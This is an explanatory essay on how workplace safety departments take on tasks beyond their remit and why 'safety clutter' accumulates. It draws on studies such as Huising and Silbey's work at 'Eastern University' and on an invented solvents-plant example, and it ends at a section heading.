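# How safety functions expand beyond their remit inside organisations, and what it costs

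## What is a safety function, and when has it gone beyond its remit?

A safety function is the part of an organisation whose assigned job is to find, assess and reduce hazards. It can be one person or a department of two hundred, and it may be called health and safety, process safety or loss prevention. Refineries, railways and building contractors have had safety functions for decades, and the companies that train the most capable AI models now have them too. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) defines the people who work in them as those whose roles exist primarily for safety management and have no core operational purpose. A chemical operator who checks a valve for leaks contributes to safety, but she is not part of the safety function because her job is to make chemicals.

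Many safety functions also end up running approvals, keeping records, chasing other departments for signatures and answering auditors' questions. Whether that is a problem depends on what job the organisation originally gave them. Descriptions of that job usually start from an old division between line and staff.

### Line and staff

Line managers direct an organisation's main work and answer for its results. In a factory, they are the plant manager, the production manager and the shift supervisors. Staff functions, such as legal, accounting and personnel, advise or support line managers without directing the main work. Safety is a staff function because safety professionals primarily "advise, warn and counsel", as InsuranceNewsNet's *Organizational Reporting Structure* puts it. *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review by the Safety and Health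 Innovation Network, quotes a definition from Daudigeos, who studied a large French construction company. Staff professionals use their professional knowledge to solve organisational problems, but they stand outside the hierarchy of authority and so "lack the legitimacy of rank".

Line managers usually own the risk, while safety staff advise, check and report. This means the manager who runs a process also decides how to run it safely, finds the money for safeguards and is accountable if someone gets hurt. The American construction body NAC (2014) puts the safety function in charge of safety administration and line leaders in charge of safety execution. When an international network of safety bodies wrote a common description of the profession, it avoided the title "Safety Manager" because it might suggest that operational managers could shift their responsibility onto safety staff. One practitioner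 in Safety+Health's *Safety conduit* says safety professionals should guide supervisors and be careful not to tell the supervisors' workers what to do.

A unit's remit is the set of tasks and decisions that the organisation has formally assigned to it. A decision right is narrower. It is the recognised authority to approve, refuse or stop something. Safety departments typically have many tasks and very few decision rights. According to Provan and colleagues, management has the overriding authority on safety decisions in its own area, while any worker may stop their own work over a safety concern. The position of safety professionals is less clear. In a study of the Australian energy sector, which the Safety and Health Innovation Network summarises, they insisted that safety was a line responsibility but also felt obliged to decide for themselves what was safe and what was unsafe.

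Giving safety advisers some authority may help. *An analysis of safety advisor roles and site safety performance* compared accident rates at 101 contractors. The average rate was lower where at least one safety adviser could give orders. It was about three times higher at firms that relied only on outside consultants than at firms with in-house safety staff, but firms with more in-house staff did not have lower rates. These are correlations, and a firm that lets its adviser give orders probably takes safety seriously in other ways too. Still, they are a reason not to assume that safety advisers should only advise.

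### Safety work and the safety of work

A safety department's work does not necessarily make people safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work from the safety of work, which is the actual prevention of harm. Safety work is activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, risk assessments and accident statistics.

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a joint talk to a forum of Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained the gap between safety work and the safety of the job itself. Rae began with what directly affects safety: the place and its equipment, the people nearby who can help or object, the way of doing the task, and the tools. Most safety work reaches these only through several steps. A company gives new workers an induction because it hopes the induction will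 change what they know, which will change how they act on site, which will prevent an injury. People can reasonably disagree about whether each step holds. Provan mentioned a 26-page method statement, a document that sets out how to do a job safely, for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. It seems very unlikely that anyone follows it when spraying.

Rae and Provan argue that organisations keep producing such things because safety work is primarily a performance, done partly for an audience. Injury prevention is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations offer evidence that they do safety work in place of evidence that their operations are safe. Rae and Provan aren't accusing organisations of fraud. An organisation that stopped performing safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its core business.

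They sort safety work into four kinds. The definitions below follow *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post hostile to their paper. The first three examples come from the inspectors' talk, where Rae described the same purposes without using the labels.

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. A meeting opens with a "safety moment", a few minutes in which someone tells a safety story. Rae had never met anyone who seriously believed that this made people safer. His explanation was that meetings have to trade safety off against other things, and for five minutes it can come first.
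- Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders. Workers may do a "Take 5", a short hazard check before a task, because they think it helps. They write it down so that they can show someone later that they did it.
- Administrative safety work sets and follows rules and requirements. Someone updates the documents in the safety management system, collects its data and files its reports.
- Physical safety work changes the work environment. A fitter bolts a guard over an exposed drive belt.

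*Smoke screen safety* accepts the paper's premise that many safety activities do nothing for the safety of work, but rejects its four categories. It argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, which a scheme made up of affirming, proving, administering and altering objects leaves out. The objection has some merit, since an adviser who spends an hour helping a crew think through an awkward lift has done something useful that fits none of the four categories neatly. But the objection is about what the profession should aim for, and the scheme is still useful for classifying what its members do each day.

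For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher observed the work for more than 240 hours. The professionals did mostly administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. The researchers report an absence of work directed at reducing safety risks to workers, and they found that the professionals often couldn't state an objective for a task. The sample is small, and a document may reduce risk in a way that an observer misses. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a safety department spends most of its hours on physical safety.

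### Four kinds of expansion

The four kinds of safety work classify tasks by purpose, whereas expansion concerns how a task came to the safety function, and from whom. An invented chemical plant, used here as an example, makes solvents and employs 250 people. Its safety department has four advisers and a one-page remit covering fire, explosion, toxic release and injury. The advisers study hazards with the engineers, walk the site, check how supervisors control dangerous jobs and report to the plant manager every month.

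The plant can add new hazards to the list, as when its board decides that the safety department will also handle work-related stress. Real organisations have made similar changes. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites Brun and Loiselle, who observed in 2002 that safety staff had to cover a wider scope and also master more specialised fields, such as ergonomics and psychology. Stress is an awkward addition because the remedy is usually to redesign jobs, which managers regard as their own responsibility. Perhaps for that reason, safety staff can be given responsibility for stress without doing much work on it. A 2017 study by Leitão and Greiner, which the review also cites, found that safety practitioners did not often work on psychosocial risks.

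Safety staff can also take on line managers' tasks. At the plant, a shift supervisor must inspect a tank and sign a written permit before anyone welds near it. A safety adviser begins to write the permits because he is quicker at it. A year later he writes all of them and investigates accidents too. In a 1995 paper that the Safety and Health Innovation Network calls seminal, Hale wrote that managers' tasks pass to safety staff because the staff know more, have more time, or the managers would probably not do the task properly unprompted. Each reason is sensible at the time, but the manager may come to see safety as someone else's job. NAC illustrates this with a scenario in which a safety professional makes "the only report" to top management on an incident, taking over an account that the line manager should have given.

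In practice, the boundary is less clear than the doctrine suggests. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, in which more than 60 per cent of respondents in every country carried out risk assessments, wrote procedures and investigated accidents. A task that one company counts as a line duty may be ordinary safety work at another, so a safety function's expansion can only be judged against its remit in its own organisation.

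Coordinating other units is harder to spot, because it grows out of legitimate work. When a plant shuts down for its annual repairs, maintenance, production, purchasing and six contractors all have jobs to do, and a safety adviser reviews the hazards of each job. She then has the only complete list, and soon she is setting the order of the jobs, warning purchasing about late gaskets and deciding who gets the crane. Some of this is part of a normal safety role. Provan and colleagues include arbitration between workers and managers, and with customers, contractors or regulators, among the usual activities. The adviser should speak up if two crews must not work above one another, but if both crews just want the crane, the dispute is about the schedule, and she is acting as the project's coordinator when she settles it.

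A safety function can also expand by supplying proof to outsiders. A large customer sends the plant a questionnaire on its safety arrangements, the insurer asks for training records, and the sales office forwards both requests to the safety department because they have "safety" in the title. *Making Your Safety Department Work*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, includes this among the roles that safety departments get pushed into, and describes it as compiling a trail of paperwork whose only function is to show compliance. This is demonstrated safety work by definition. The other expansions can involve any kind of safety work and sometimes, as with the crane, work unrelated to safety.

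### Decided and accumulated expansion

The department's work grew when the plant's board voted to make it responsible for stress, and also when the permits moved there without a vote. Only the board's decision has a date, a reason and a group of people who could reverse it.

A model by van Wassenhove and colleagues (2022), reported by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, helps to explain the difference. In the model, influential people show safety staff what they expect through formal instructions, feedback, and subtler encouragement or discouragement, and the staff act on these cues. In the cases they studied, regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, the managers conveyed that interest, and the safety professional's job came to centre on demonstrating compliance. This can happen without anyone rewriting a job description. At the plant, a supervisor who thanks the adviser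 for the permits every morning has in effect reassigned that task to the adviser.

For this reason, a written remit is of little use in judging how far an expansion has gone. According to the review, job titles also probably shape what safety staff do less than the organisation's size and structure do. The plant manager would learn more from a diary of one ordinary week. She could mark each task as part of the remit, added by a recorded decision, or added without one. Tasks in the last group deserve a closer look, though they are not always the worse ones, since a board can deliberately order something useless and an adviser can drift into a job that badly needed doing.

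### When expansion is excessive

Expansion is sometimes justified because hazards change. A plant that begins to handle a new toxic gas, for example, should widen its safety department's remit. Handing all safety work back to line managers does not solve the problem of overreach. EHS Today's *Can Line Ownership of Safety Succeed?* argues that health and safety is a complicated technical field that needs specialists, and notes that staff cuts typically follow when companies make line managers responsible. A manager who argues that supervisors should own safety may be right about accountability and also want to save money.

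Showing that a safety function has expanded is not enough to call the expansion excessive. It helps to ask who assigned each task, who would otherwise do it, and what it displaces. The answers differ from one part of the plant to another.

The board assigned the stress programme to the department, and no other department would have taken it on. It displaced no existing work because the board paid for a fifth adviser. The programme therefore expanded the department's remit legitimately. The permit work fails on all three counts. Nobody with the authority to assign it did so, and the shift supervisors, who know the state of the tanks that day, would otherwise write the permits. The work takes 25 hours a week, and the department's site walks have fallen from 40 hours a week to 15. The department has lost most of its independent view of the site, and it now checks permits that its own adviser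 wrote.

The shutdown is less clear. The plant manager once asked the adviser to "keep an eye on the schedule", which is an assignment of a sort, but a maintenance planner could do the job. If the planner would miss dangerous overlaps between crews, the plant might reasonably leave those with the adviser and give the planner the crane and the gaskets. The customer questionnaires matter to the business for the reason Rae and Provan give: the plant can't sell solvents to customers who don't believe it is safe. Somebody should therefore answer them, but the adviser needn't fill in every page, because the sales office could assemble the file and ask her to check the technical answers.

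Displacement is the hardest of the three to judge. The plant manager can count the lost hours of site walks, but she can't readily say how many injuries those hours would have prevented. She also can't assume that the old tasks were all valuable, because Provan and colleagues find no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety outcomes. Some of the tasks may have been safety clutter, meaning procedures and paperwork that make nothing safer, and losing those does little harm. The adviser may also find it hard to hand the permits back if his pay and priorities depend on the production manager. The plant manager can establish that one named task has displaced another, and then ask whether anyone who understood both would have made that trade.

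## Why do safety staff end up coordinating other people's work?

At the solvents plant, the safety adviser ended up deciding who got the crane because she had the only complete list of the shutdown jobs. She had acquired a coordination role, making the work of separate units fit together. Nobody planned this, but someone who knew the plant well could have predicted it.

Hazards cross the boundaries between departments. Ajslev, Møller and Nimb, in *Occupational Safety and Health Coordinators*, quote a safety coordinator on a Danish building site who saw a crane lifting loads above a street. The lift was the crane crew's job, but it put pedestrians, cyclists and drivers outside the site at risk, so he told the crew to stop the traffic. In a university laboratory, a professor may be responsible for a fume hood with a broken sash, the sliding window that keeps vapours in, but only the facilities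 office can repair it. According to DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, a chemical safety group's excerpts from a study of university laboratories, many of the faults that inspectors kept finding were of this kind, and the facilities office was notoriously behind with its work, so someone had to chase the repairs.

Written rules help, but they never fit every case. Suppose the solvents plant forbids welding within 15 metres of an open drum. A contractor is about to weld 20 metres from one, in a covered bay where vapour collects. He is obeying the rule and may still start a fire. Someone has to notice, find out whose drum it is and persuade the warehouse to move it. The plant could add covered bays to the rule, but next year's shutdown will bring a different problem.

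Safety staff are well placed to coordinate other people's work because they are among the few people who may ask questions in every department. If a maintenance planner walked into the warehouse and asked what was in the drums, the foreman might tell him to mind his own business, but the foreman expects that question from a safety adviser. After a few weeks of asking, she knows things about the warehouse and maintenance that neither knows about the other, so people start to ask her questions, at first about hazards and later about anything that involves another department.

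### The arithmetic of a hub

Sending questions through one person also reduces the number of links needed. The shutdown involves 12 units: maintenance, production, purchasing, the laboratory, the warehouse, the gatehouse and six contractors. If every unit deals directly with every other, there are 66 links (12 × 11 ÷ 2, because each link joins two units). If they all deal with one coordinator instead, there are 12.

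In general, n units need n(n − 1)/2 links without a coordinator and n links with one. Three units need three links either way, but the difference grows quickly as more units are added. A seventh contractor at the plant would add 12 links without a coordinator and only one with a coordinator.

The figure of 66 is a maximum, since some units, such as the gatehouse and the laboratory, may have nothing to discuss. Crews who know each other's work can often settle things on the spot, whereas a coordinator must understand a little about 12 different jobs, and everyone waits when she is overloaded. But a coordinator cuts each unit's contacts from 11 to one, so every manager at the plant has a reason to send her questions. The extra load falls on her, because she goes from no contacts to 12.

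A maintenance planner, or any other hub, would work just as well arithmetically. The safety adviser gets the job because she already has the list and nobody minds her asking.

### Eastern University

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes how a coordination role developed at Eastern University, a pseudonym for a large research university in the eastern United States. From 2001 to 2007, a team of ethnographers sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed staff and collected documents there.

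Eastern had more than 500 laboratories, which used combinations of radioactive, biological and chemical materials. For about half a century, separate groups of specialists had looked after the different hazards and largely managed themselves. The university had no record of a toxic emission, a spill or a radioactive leak when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it in 1999. In five days the inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both the agency and the university regarded all but one as minor, but the inspectors were troubled that they couldn't tell who was responsible for what. One laboratory might be a model of good practice, while another had no accidents but couldn't show what it did to prevent them.

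Eastern settled the matter without a trial and promised to build a management system for environment, health and safety within five years. The system consisted of manuals, checklists, training courses and databases meant to let general managers oversee compliance without being experts. It moved responsibility from the specialists to the scientists and their departments. In excerpts that DCHAS published, the university's attorney told the committee designing the system that it could give professors helpers, provided that the professors remained responsible. She accepted that the person who did everything might not be the person responsible, which leaves a lot of work to the helpers.

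The helpers were a new group of safety coordinators, usually one per academic department. They had worked in laboratories but weren't experts on the hazards. The biology department's coordinator, for example, had been a technician at a research hospital. The specialists mostly ignored them. One specialist said they had learned to treat any university-wide initiative this way and "ignore it until it goes away". The official checklist wasn't much help either. It included the question "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?" but didn't define appropriate storage or specify whether a bottle left on a bench for five minutes was in use.

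The coordinators learned how little the rules settled when scientists asked how many feet they had to leave free in the corridors. The city required clear exits and main corridors, but left its inspectors to judge whether an object would hinder an evacuation. Eastern's corridors held bicycles, freezers, centrifuges and experiments in progress. One coordinator took the question to the safety specialist, who had no number to give because he judged each corridor by its building, its occupants and what they did there. The scientists were anxious for an answer because a city inspector had recently emptied a whole building and kept it empty until he was satisfied with the corridors, and such an interruption can ruin an experiment.

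### What could go down the drain

Huising and Silbey traced more than 30 such questions from when someone raised them until they were settled. They call the coordinators' approach relational regulation, which means keeping daily activity close to the rules, without expecting a perfect match, by understanding and using the relationships among the people who do the work. They identified four practices in this approach and illustrate all four with the question of what researchers could pour down a laboratory sink.

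The coordinators began by comparing notes, which Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap". A senior administrator had arranged weekly meetings so that the coordinators could support one another and complain in confidence about scientists. Within half an hour of starting the first meeting, they were using it to work out what they didn't know, and the whole group had taken on a problem from one laboratory. A biosafety specialist had told one coordinator to sterilise animal waste with bleach, but also that bleach couldn't go down the drain. Another coordinator warned that the specialist knew biosafety well but tended to overlook sewer and waste regulations.

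The coordinators then asked anyone who might know something, whatever their official role. Huising and Silbey call this "inquiring without constraint". One coordinator's spouse said that a 10 per cent bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. The laboratories soaked blood in bleach for anything from one to 30 minutes, and after more questions the coordinators settled on 20. They also found that some scientists were pouring chemicals into small sinks inside their fume hoods because they believed that something in the basement purified the waste. One coordinator called this "alchemy in the basement". Another had a contact in the facilities department and went to find out whether it was true.

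"Integrating pluralistic accounts" meant fitting the conflicting answers together, because no single person could have given the coordinators the full explanation. One old building used to have its own treatment facility. Several 1960s buildings had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, and pipes from older buildings ran to them. Forty years of renovations removed some of the tanks and disconnected some of the pipes. Scientists who moved to another building kept their pouring habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The specialists knew about some of the tanks and had adjusted their advice to each building, but they hadn't explained why, so the advice looked inconsistent.

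Finally, the coordinators settled on a rule that was good enough, which Huising and Silbey call "crafting pragmatic accommodations". A sticker above the sinks now lists 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain. Researchers must bottle everything else for a contractor to collect. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would create more waste for collection than necessary. A list tailored to each building could indeed have allowed more down the drain. The coordinators preferred a cautious rule because they believed more people would follow it.

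### The conditions, and the work that managers didn't see

It is hard to imagine a busy inspector reconstructing the history of a university's plumbing. Huising and Silbey name three conditions that made this kind of work possible at Eastern:

- The coordinators faced outside scrutiny. The EPA was going to return, and city and state inspectors could turn up too.
- They had slack time. Their job description fixed only three things to a timetable: an annual meeting with the laboratories' safety representatives, two inspections of the laboratories a year and a monthly university-wide meeting.
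- Their superiors practised what Huising and Silbey call macromanagement, the opposite of micromanagement. The coordinators worked out the details of their own jobs and could argue with the leaders of the safety office.

Huising and Silbey describe these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. However, they studied a single university where all three were present, and to show that any one was necessary they would have needed a similar university without it. The argument for slack time is still persuasive, because visits to the archives and the facilities department took hours that a fully scheduled employee wouldn't have had.

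In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA returned, declared the university compliant and lifted the decree. It accepted some rule-breaking in the laboratories because Eastern could now detect violations and respond to them. According to DCHAS, the audit also found that many professors and some administrators didn't know the written system well, so the system can't fully explain the result. The outcome also doesn't establish that the laboratories became safer, because Eastern had a clean record on spills and leaks before the system existed and there was little visible harm to reduce.

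Senior managers couldn't see the work that made their system function. They noticed that some coordinators were technically strong, creative and productive, and attributed this to individual ability. The coordinators they admired were at the centre of a network whose members shared questions, contacts and answers. A few coordinators stayed out of it, and some of them left within months. New coordinators didn't necessarily join the network. Members never described their methods as a procedure, even to one another.

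A manager who sees a half-empty timetable may fill it with extra inspections without realising that this ends the weekly inquiries. She may also replace a departing coordinator with someone equally able and still lose the contact in facilities. Huising and Silbey warn that an organisation can't count on such collaboration to appear by itself.

### Menial work and authority

The coordinators had to win the scientists' cooperation without much expertise, though expertise might not have been enough. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of specialists at Eastern who had similar qualifications and legal mandates but very different success with the same scientists.

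Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. Huising followed the two groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for 22 months. She also did 61 formal interviews with professionals, coordinators and directors. She compared the groups in the 71 laboratories they both oversaw, so differences in the scientists they worked with can't explain the result.

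Both groups reviewed experiments, helped with licences and trained researchers. The biosafety officers left most of the remaining work to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories, and they rarely visited except for annual inspections and training. The health physicists did this work themselves, delivering supplies, collecting waste, cleaning up spills and checking floors and sinks for contamination at least once every two weeks. Huising calls these chores scut work, a hospital term for menial tasks that someone less qualified could do. A health physicist with a doctorate in nuclear medicine might lie on his back under a bench to check a sink trap.

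The health physicists learned things from the chores that weren't in the paperwork. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years watched for tension in a laboratory, because people close to a discovery or a publication make mistakes. Regular visits also let them correct people privately. When a health physicist found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, he listened to the researcher's complaints about her training, told her how to fix the mistake and arranged for the group to retrain the laboratory within a week. The managers never heard about it. The biosafety officers dealt with similar mistakes through formal reprimands at annual inspections. The researchers, who were honestly confused about the disposal rules, complained to managers.

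The health physicists also did favours. The most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change dirty exhaust filters because an outside contractor would have taken several days. The group lent its laboratory to a professor who was short of space during renovations, and moved his refrigerators. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, biology staff spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside technicians to move their chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took less than five minutes to promise that his group would move the radioactive materials itself if the laboratories stopped using them two days beforehand.

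Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists' requirements, all of which the health physicists settled inside the laboratories. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers' requirements, the officers settled two and the other 11 reached managers. One concerned a rule that laboratory doors must stay closed. Both groups had this rule, and researchers with their hands full disliked it equally. The health physicists sympathised but insisted on it, and came back the next day to check. The departmental coordinators took the biosafety officers' version to a manager, learned that no regulation specifically required it and got it changed.

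The biosafety officers had to write down their procedures, and managers then passed much of the officers' oversight to the departments. Managers also moved responsibility for needles and other biological sharps from the biosafety officers to the health physicists, who got extra staff and money in return. The health physicists' remit had grown because they were good at menial work.

Huising says the health physicists had built relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. Her study is the strongest case that work outside the remit can strengthen a safety function. Collecting radioactive waste was arguably within their remit, but changing filters and lending out a laboratory were not. These favours earned them goodwill and information from the people whose habits determined whether the rules worked, and the routine chores kept them close to the hazards. At the solvents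 plant, an adviser who fills in customer questionnaires at her desk gets neither benefit, so the argument doesn't cover every chore a safety department takes on.

Huising measured authority, and she doesn't claim that it prevented accidents. Before the management system arrived, the groups' different habits had made no difference to recorded accidents or failures. Settling problems privately may also hide a shared cause. If ten laboratories each put a needle in the wrong container and nobody records it, managers can't tell that the training is at fault.

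The setting also mattered. Researchers' complaints threatened the biosafety officers only once the new system let managers collect them. The scientists also had higher status than the safety staff. One professor introduced a health physicist to his laboratory by saying "he is here to tell you about some bullshit". Huising thinks expertise is more likely to be enough when the people being advised have lower status.

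### Building sites and a hospital

On European building sites, some safety staff have coordination as their formal job. Since 1992, EU law has required the owner of a larger construction project to appoint a safety coordinator for the design and construction phases. Ajslev and colleagues asked 79 industry experts to name the best coordinators in Denmark. Of the 24 people who received at least two nominations, 12 took part. The researchers followed each one on some workdays, then interviewed them for an hour and a half on average.

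The coordinators were proud of their central role in solving problems among the many firms on a site. All 12 also described being seen as what one called a "necessary evil". Eight described being left out of decisions about resources and planning. One had a single day a week to coordinate the construction phase of a €67 million project, and most had worked on projects where coordination had been sold as a free extra. The law had given them a coordination role without guaranteeing the hours to do it. Some avoided the problem by itemising the time they needed for site walks, meetings and reports, and their estimates usually weren't cut.

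Two other Danish studies suggest how broad the job has become. *The competences of successful safety and health coordinators in construction projects* (2020) used earlier literature and an expert survey to identify the skills the job requires, a list that Ajslev and colleagues describe as long. *The art of role-switching* (2023) starts from the observation that coordinators must attend to many roles.

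Ajslev and colleagues argue that coordinators who constantly have to defend their position may do less to prevent risks as a result. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how coordinators divided their hours. They also reason that if the best coordinators struggle, others probably struggle at least as much. But the best coordinators could struggle more, because a coordinator with high standards may start more arguments than one who lets things pass.

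The hospital evidence is thinner. *The hospital safety coordinator as "practical author"* (Lentz, Lauver and Johs-Artisensi, 2010) examined one coordinator, using printed material for new employees, an orientation presentation, and interviews with the coordinator and mid-level supervisors. The coordinator both insisted on the rules and appealed to moral duty, which resembles the health physicists' mixture of firmness and sympathy. The researchers concluded that employees felt authorised to do more than the rules required, but acknowledge that they inferred employees' views and behaviour mainly from what supervisors told them.

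### How common is it?

An ethnographer at a single site can watch a coordination role grow and see what people do at each stage, but can't tell what share of safety departments it happens in. Researchers also often choose a site for reasons that make it unusual. Huising and Silbey chose Eastern as an exemplary case, with committed leaders and abundant resources, and its coordinators had unusually open timetables. A refinery that schedules every hour of its safety staff's week may be quite different. The two Eastern studies share a university and an author, so they don't independently confirm each other.

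In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) used ethnographic data from trucking, manufacturing and scientific research, and found that people in the same organisation saw regulators as allies, threats or obstacles. The differences seemed to depend on people's expertise, their autonomy and how often they met the regulators. This fits Huising's finding that regular contact matters, and suggests that it matters outside universities too. But Gray and Silbey offer the link with compliance as a hypothesis, and their typology doesn't measure how many safety departments coordinate other units.

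To estimate that, someone would have to choose organisations at random and record what their safety staff did over several ordinary weeks. Asking the managers wouldn't be enough, since the managers at Eastern couldn't see the work.

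## Why does a safety function's remit grow more easily than it shrinks?

When managers at Eastern moved biological sharps to the health physicists, the biosafety officers lost a task. Safety departments don't often lose one outright. The adviser at the solvents plant who took over the permits could give them back to the shift supervisors tomorrow, but his department may well still be writing them in ten years, along with other work it has taken on since.

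Much of the recent discussion of this problem starts from a 2018 paper by Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker, which introduced the term "safety clutter" for pointless roles, activities and paperwork. Clutter differs from an expanded remit, because some expansion is useful and some clutter was in the remit from the start. But someone, usually in the safety department, has to issue each form, file it and chase the people who haven't filled it in.

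In *How to reduce safety clutter*, a Safety Labs by Slice podcast interview, Rae explained that nobody had run a project specifically on clutter. Researchers on other projects had spent weeks or months at workplaces, watching the work, chatting to people and sitting in on managers' meetings. The team pooled these observations, looked for patterns, and asked safety practitioners and organisations which of the tentative conclusions they recognised and which they disputed. This is a good way to learn how clutter arises, but not how much of it there is, and researchers who swap stories probably remember the absurd ones best.

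### How clutter arises

In one example of what Rae and his co-authors call duplication, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five inductions before he could enter a site. The client and the contractor each ran a general induction and a project induction, and the site had its own. Auditors check both the client and the contractor, so each wants its own record that the worker attended. A project manager who finds the general induction too vague can add a better one but can't drop the original, and company rules may require both to cover the same ten topics.

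Generalisation means applying a rule where its hazard is absent. Rae heard of a manager who had to confirm that a site was following all ten of his company's essential safety rules. One rule covered work at height, but nobody there was doing any, so he asked someone to put up a ladder. Similarly, if everyone on a hazardous site must take a course, the cleaners who work only in its offices must take it too. Exempting them could make things worse, because the company might then want another form, a risk assessment showing that they never enter the hazardous area.

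Symbolic application is harder to define. The episode notes for *What is safety clutter*, from Rae and Provan's podcast The Safety of Work, list it immediately after generalisation. *Streamlining Health and Safety*, a blog post by the software vendor ecoPortal, describes it as needless practices that verge on patronising. An accounts office that disciplines staff for not holding the handrail, because the company wants one safety culture everywhere, seems to fit. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of American building sites by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, lists only the other three mechanisms when summarising the 2018 paper, so symbolic application is probably best treated as a variety of generalisation.

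Over-specification arises because no procedure can include every step. Each time something goes wrong, someone adds the step that would have helped. When a crew then uses the same procedure for a slightly different job, half the steps don't apply. Rae's example is a vehicle checklist that includes checking that the fuel cap is on, so the driver of an electric car has to lie or do something pointless every morning.

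### Adding and removing

The general manager for safety at one company complained to Rae about the Take 5 hazard check, and Rae couldn't understand why he didn't abolish it. The manager could have introduced the Take 5 on a whim, with no evidence that it would work, but to remove it he needed the board's approval and evidence that it wasn't working. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher in the same group at Griffith University, says in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that people in every organisation they studied demanded strong evidence before removing a safety practice but none before adding one.

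Organisations also have far more occasions to add safety work than to remove it. Auditors never tell a company that it is doing too much. Accident investigators almost never recommend doing less, although Rae knows of one exception, the Hidden report on the Clapham Junction rail crash, which named the accumulation of railway rules among the causes. Nobody is hired as a safety manager for promising to change nothing for six months. A supervisor who writes a report wants it to contain recommendations, and the two managers above him each add one because they want to contribute.

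Shire calls the combined result a "ratchet effect". Provan (2020) gives a good example in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for an Australian safety regulator. A company made drivers fill in a form with their route and planned breaks, and a manager signed it. A couple of years later, the company installed a system that tracked every vehicle in real time, with an operations centre watching round the clock, but the drivers still filled in the form. When Provan asked why, people first defended the form and then conceded that they probably didn't need it any more.

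Evidence that a safety activity doesn't work doesn't necessarily lead an organisation to drop it. Rae and his colleagues suggested that organisations could test an activity in a controlled trial and drop it if it failed. They have since run such trials, and Rae believes they showed quite conclusively that some activities didn't work as people thought and were detrimental. The companies are still using those activities, even though they went to considerable trouble to support the trials.

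Caution about removing safety measures is defensible. RMIT University's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* warns that removing clutter without evidence about unintended consequences is risky. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies, points out that nobody has properly tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter. A relief valve that has never opened can look useless and still be needed. But if the stakes justify asking for evidence before removing a precaution, they also justify asking for some before adding one.

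A manager's own incentives can make her more cautious than is reasonable. Suppose the solvents plant has a one-in-five chance of a serious accident each year, and the plant manager abolishes a hazard form that makes no difference to that chance. There is about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one accident in the next five years, and after any accident someone may ask why she scrapped the form. Her risk of blame depends on how often accidents happen, and hardly at all on whether the form worked. If she had added a useless form instead, she would have looked careful after the same accidents.

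### The flange rule

The solvents plant can also show how a sensible rule becomes excessive. A fitter burns his arm when he opens a flange, a bolted joint between two pipes, on a distillation line that still holds hot solvent. The investigator finds that the drain had blocked. She recommends that a second person check that a distillation line is empty before anyone opens it, and the plant manager approves the rule. Fitters open these lines 40 times a year and each check takes half an hour, so the rule adds 20 hours of work a year.

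A year later, a customer's auditor asks why the rule covers only one unit when others also carry solvent. The safety adviser has to answer him before the contract comes up for renewal. He could work through the drawings with the engineers and list every line that carries something dangerous, but that would take a fortnight. Instead he deletes the words "in the distillation unit". The rule now applies to all 1,200 line openings a year, of which 800 are on cold-water pipes. The fitters are too busy to check one another's work, so the safety department supplies the second person. This takes 600 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job, including 400 hours on cold-water pipes.

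After another two years, the maintenance foreman asks for an exemption for cold-water pipes. The adviser says he can't change a rule that the plant manager signed. The plant manager says the rule closed both an accident recommendation and an audit finding, so she wants the insurer and the customer to agree first. The insurer never asked for the check but won't put in writing that it is unnecessary. The customer's auditor has left, and his successor doesn't know the history. Head office has meanwhile copied the rule to three other plants and won't let one site depart from a group standard.

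One person extended the rule in an afternoon, but exempting the cold-water pipes requires agreement from the plant manager, the insurer, the customer and head office. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the request succeeds about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The rule would usually stay in place even though each of them was more likely than not to approve the exemption.

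The numbers are invented, but most of the steps have real counterparts. Provan describes companies that used permits for high-risk jobs, thought they worked, and extended them to every job. Workers then wrote five or ten times as many permits and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently. A consultant told Lim and colleagues that a method statement starts small, people add to it after every incident or near miss, and within a few years it runs to 20, 30 or 50 pages because "nobody ever takes anything out". One participant in the study by Raheemy and colleagues said that after an accident, managers wanted everyone to repeat training they had already done. There is less direct evidence for the final step, where nobody has the authority to withdraw a rule, and in the Take 5 case the board could have agreed to the withdrawal.

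### Professional territory

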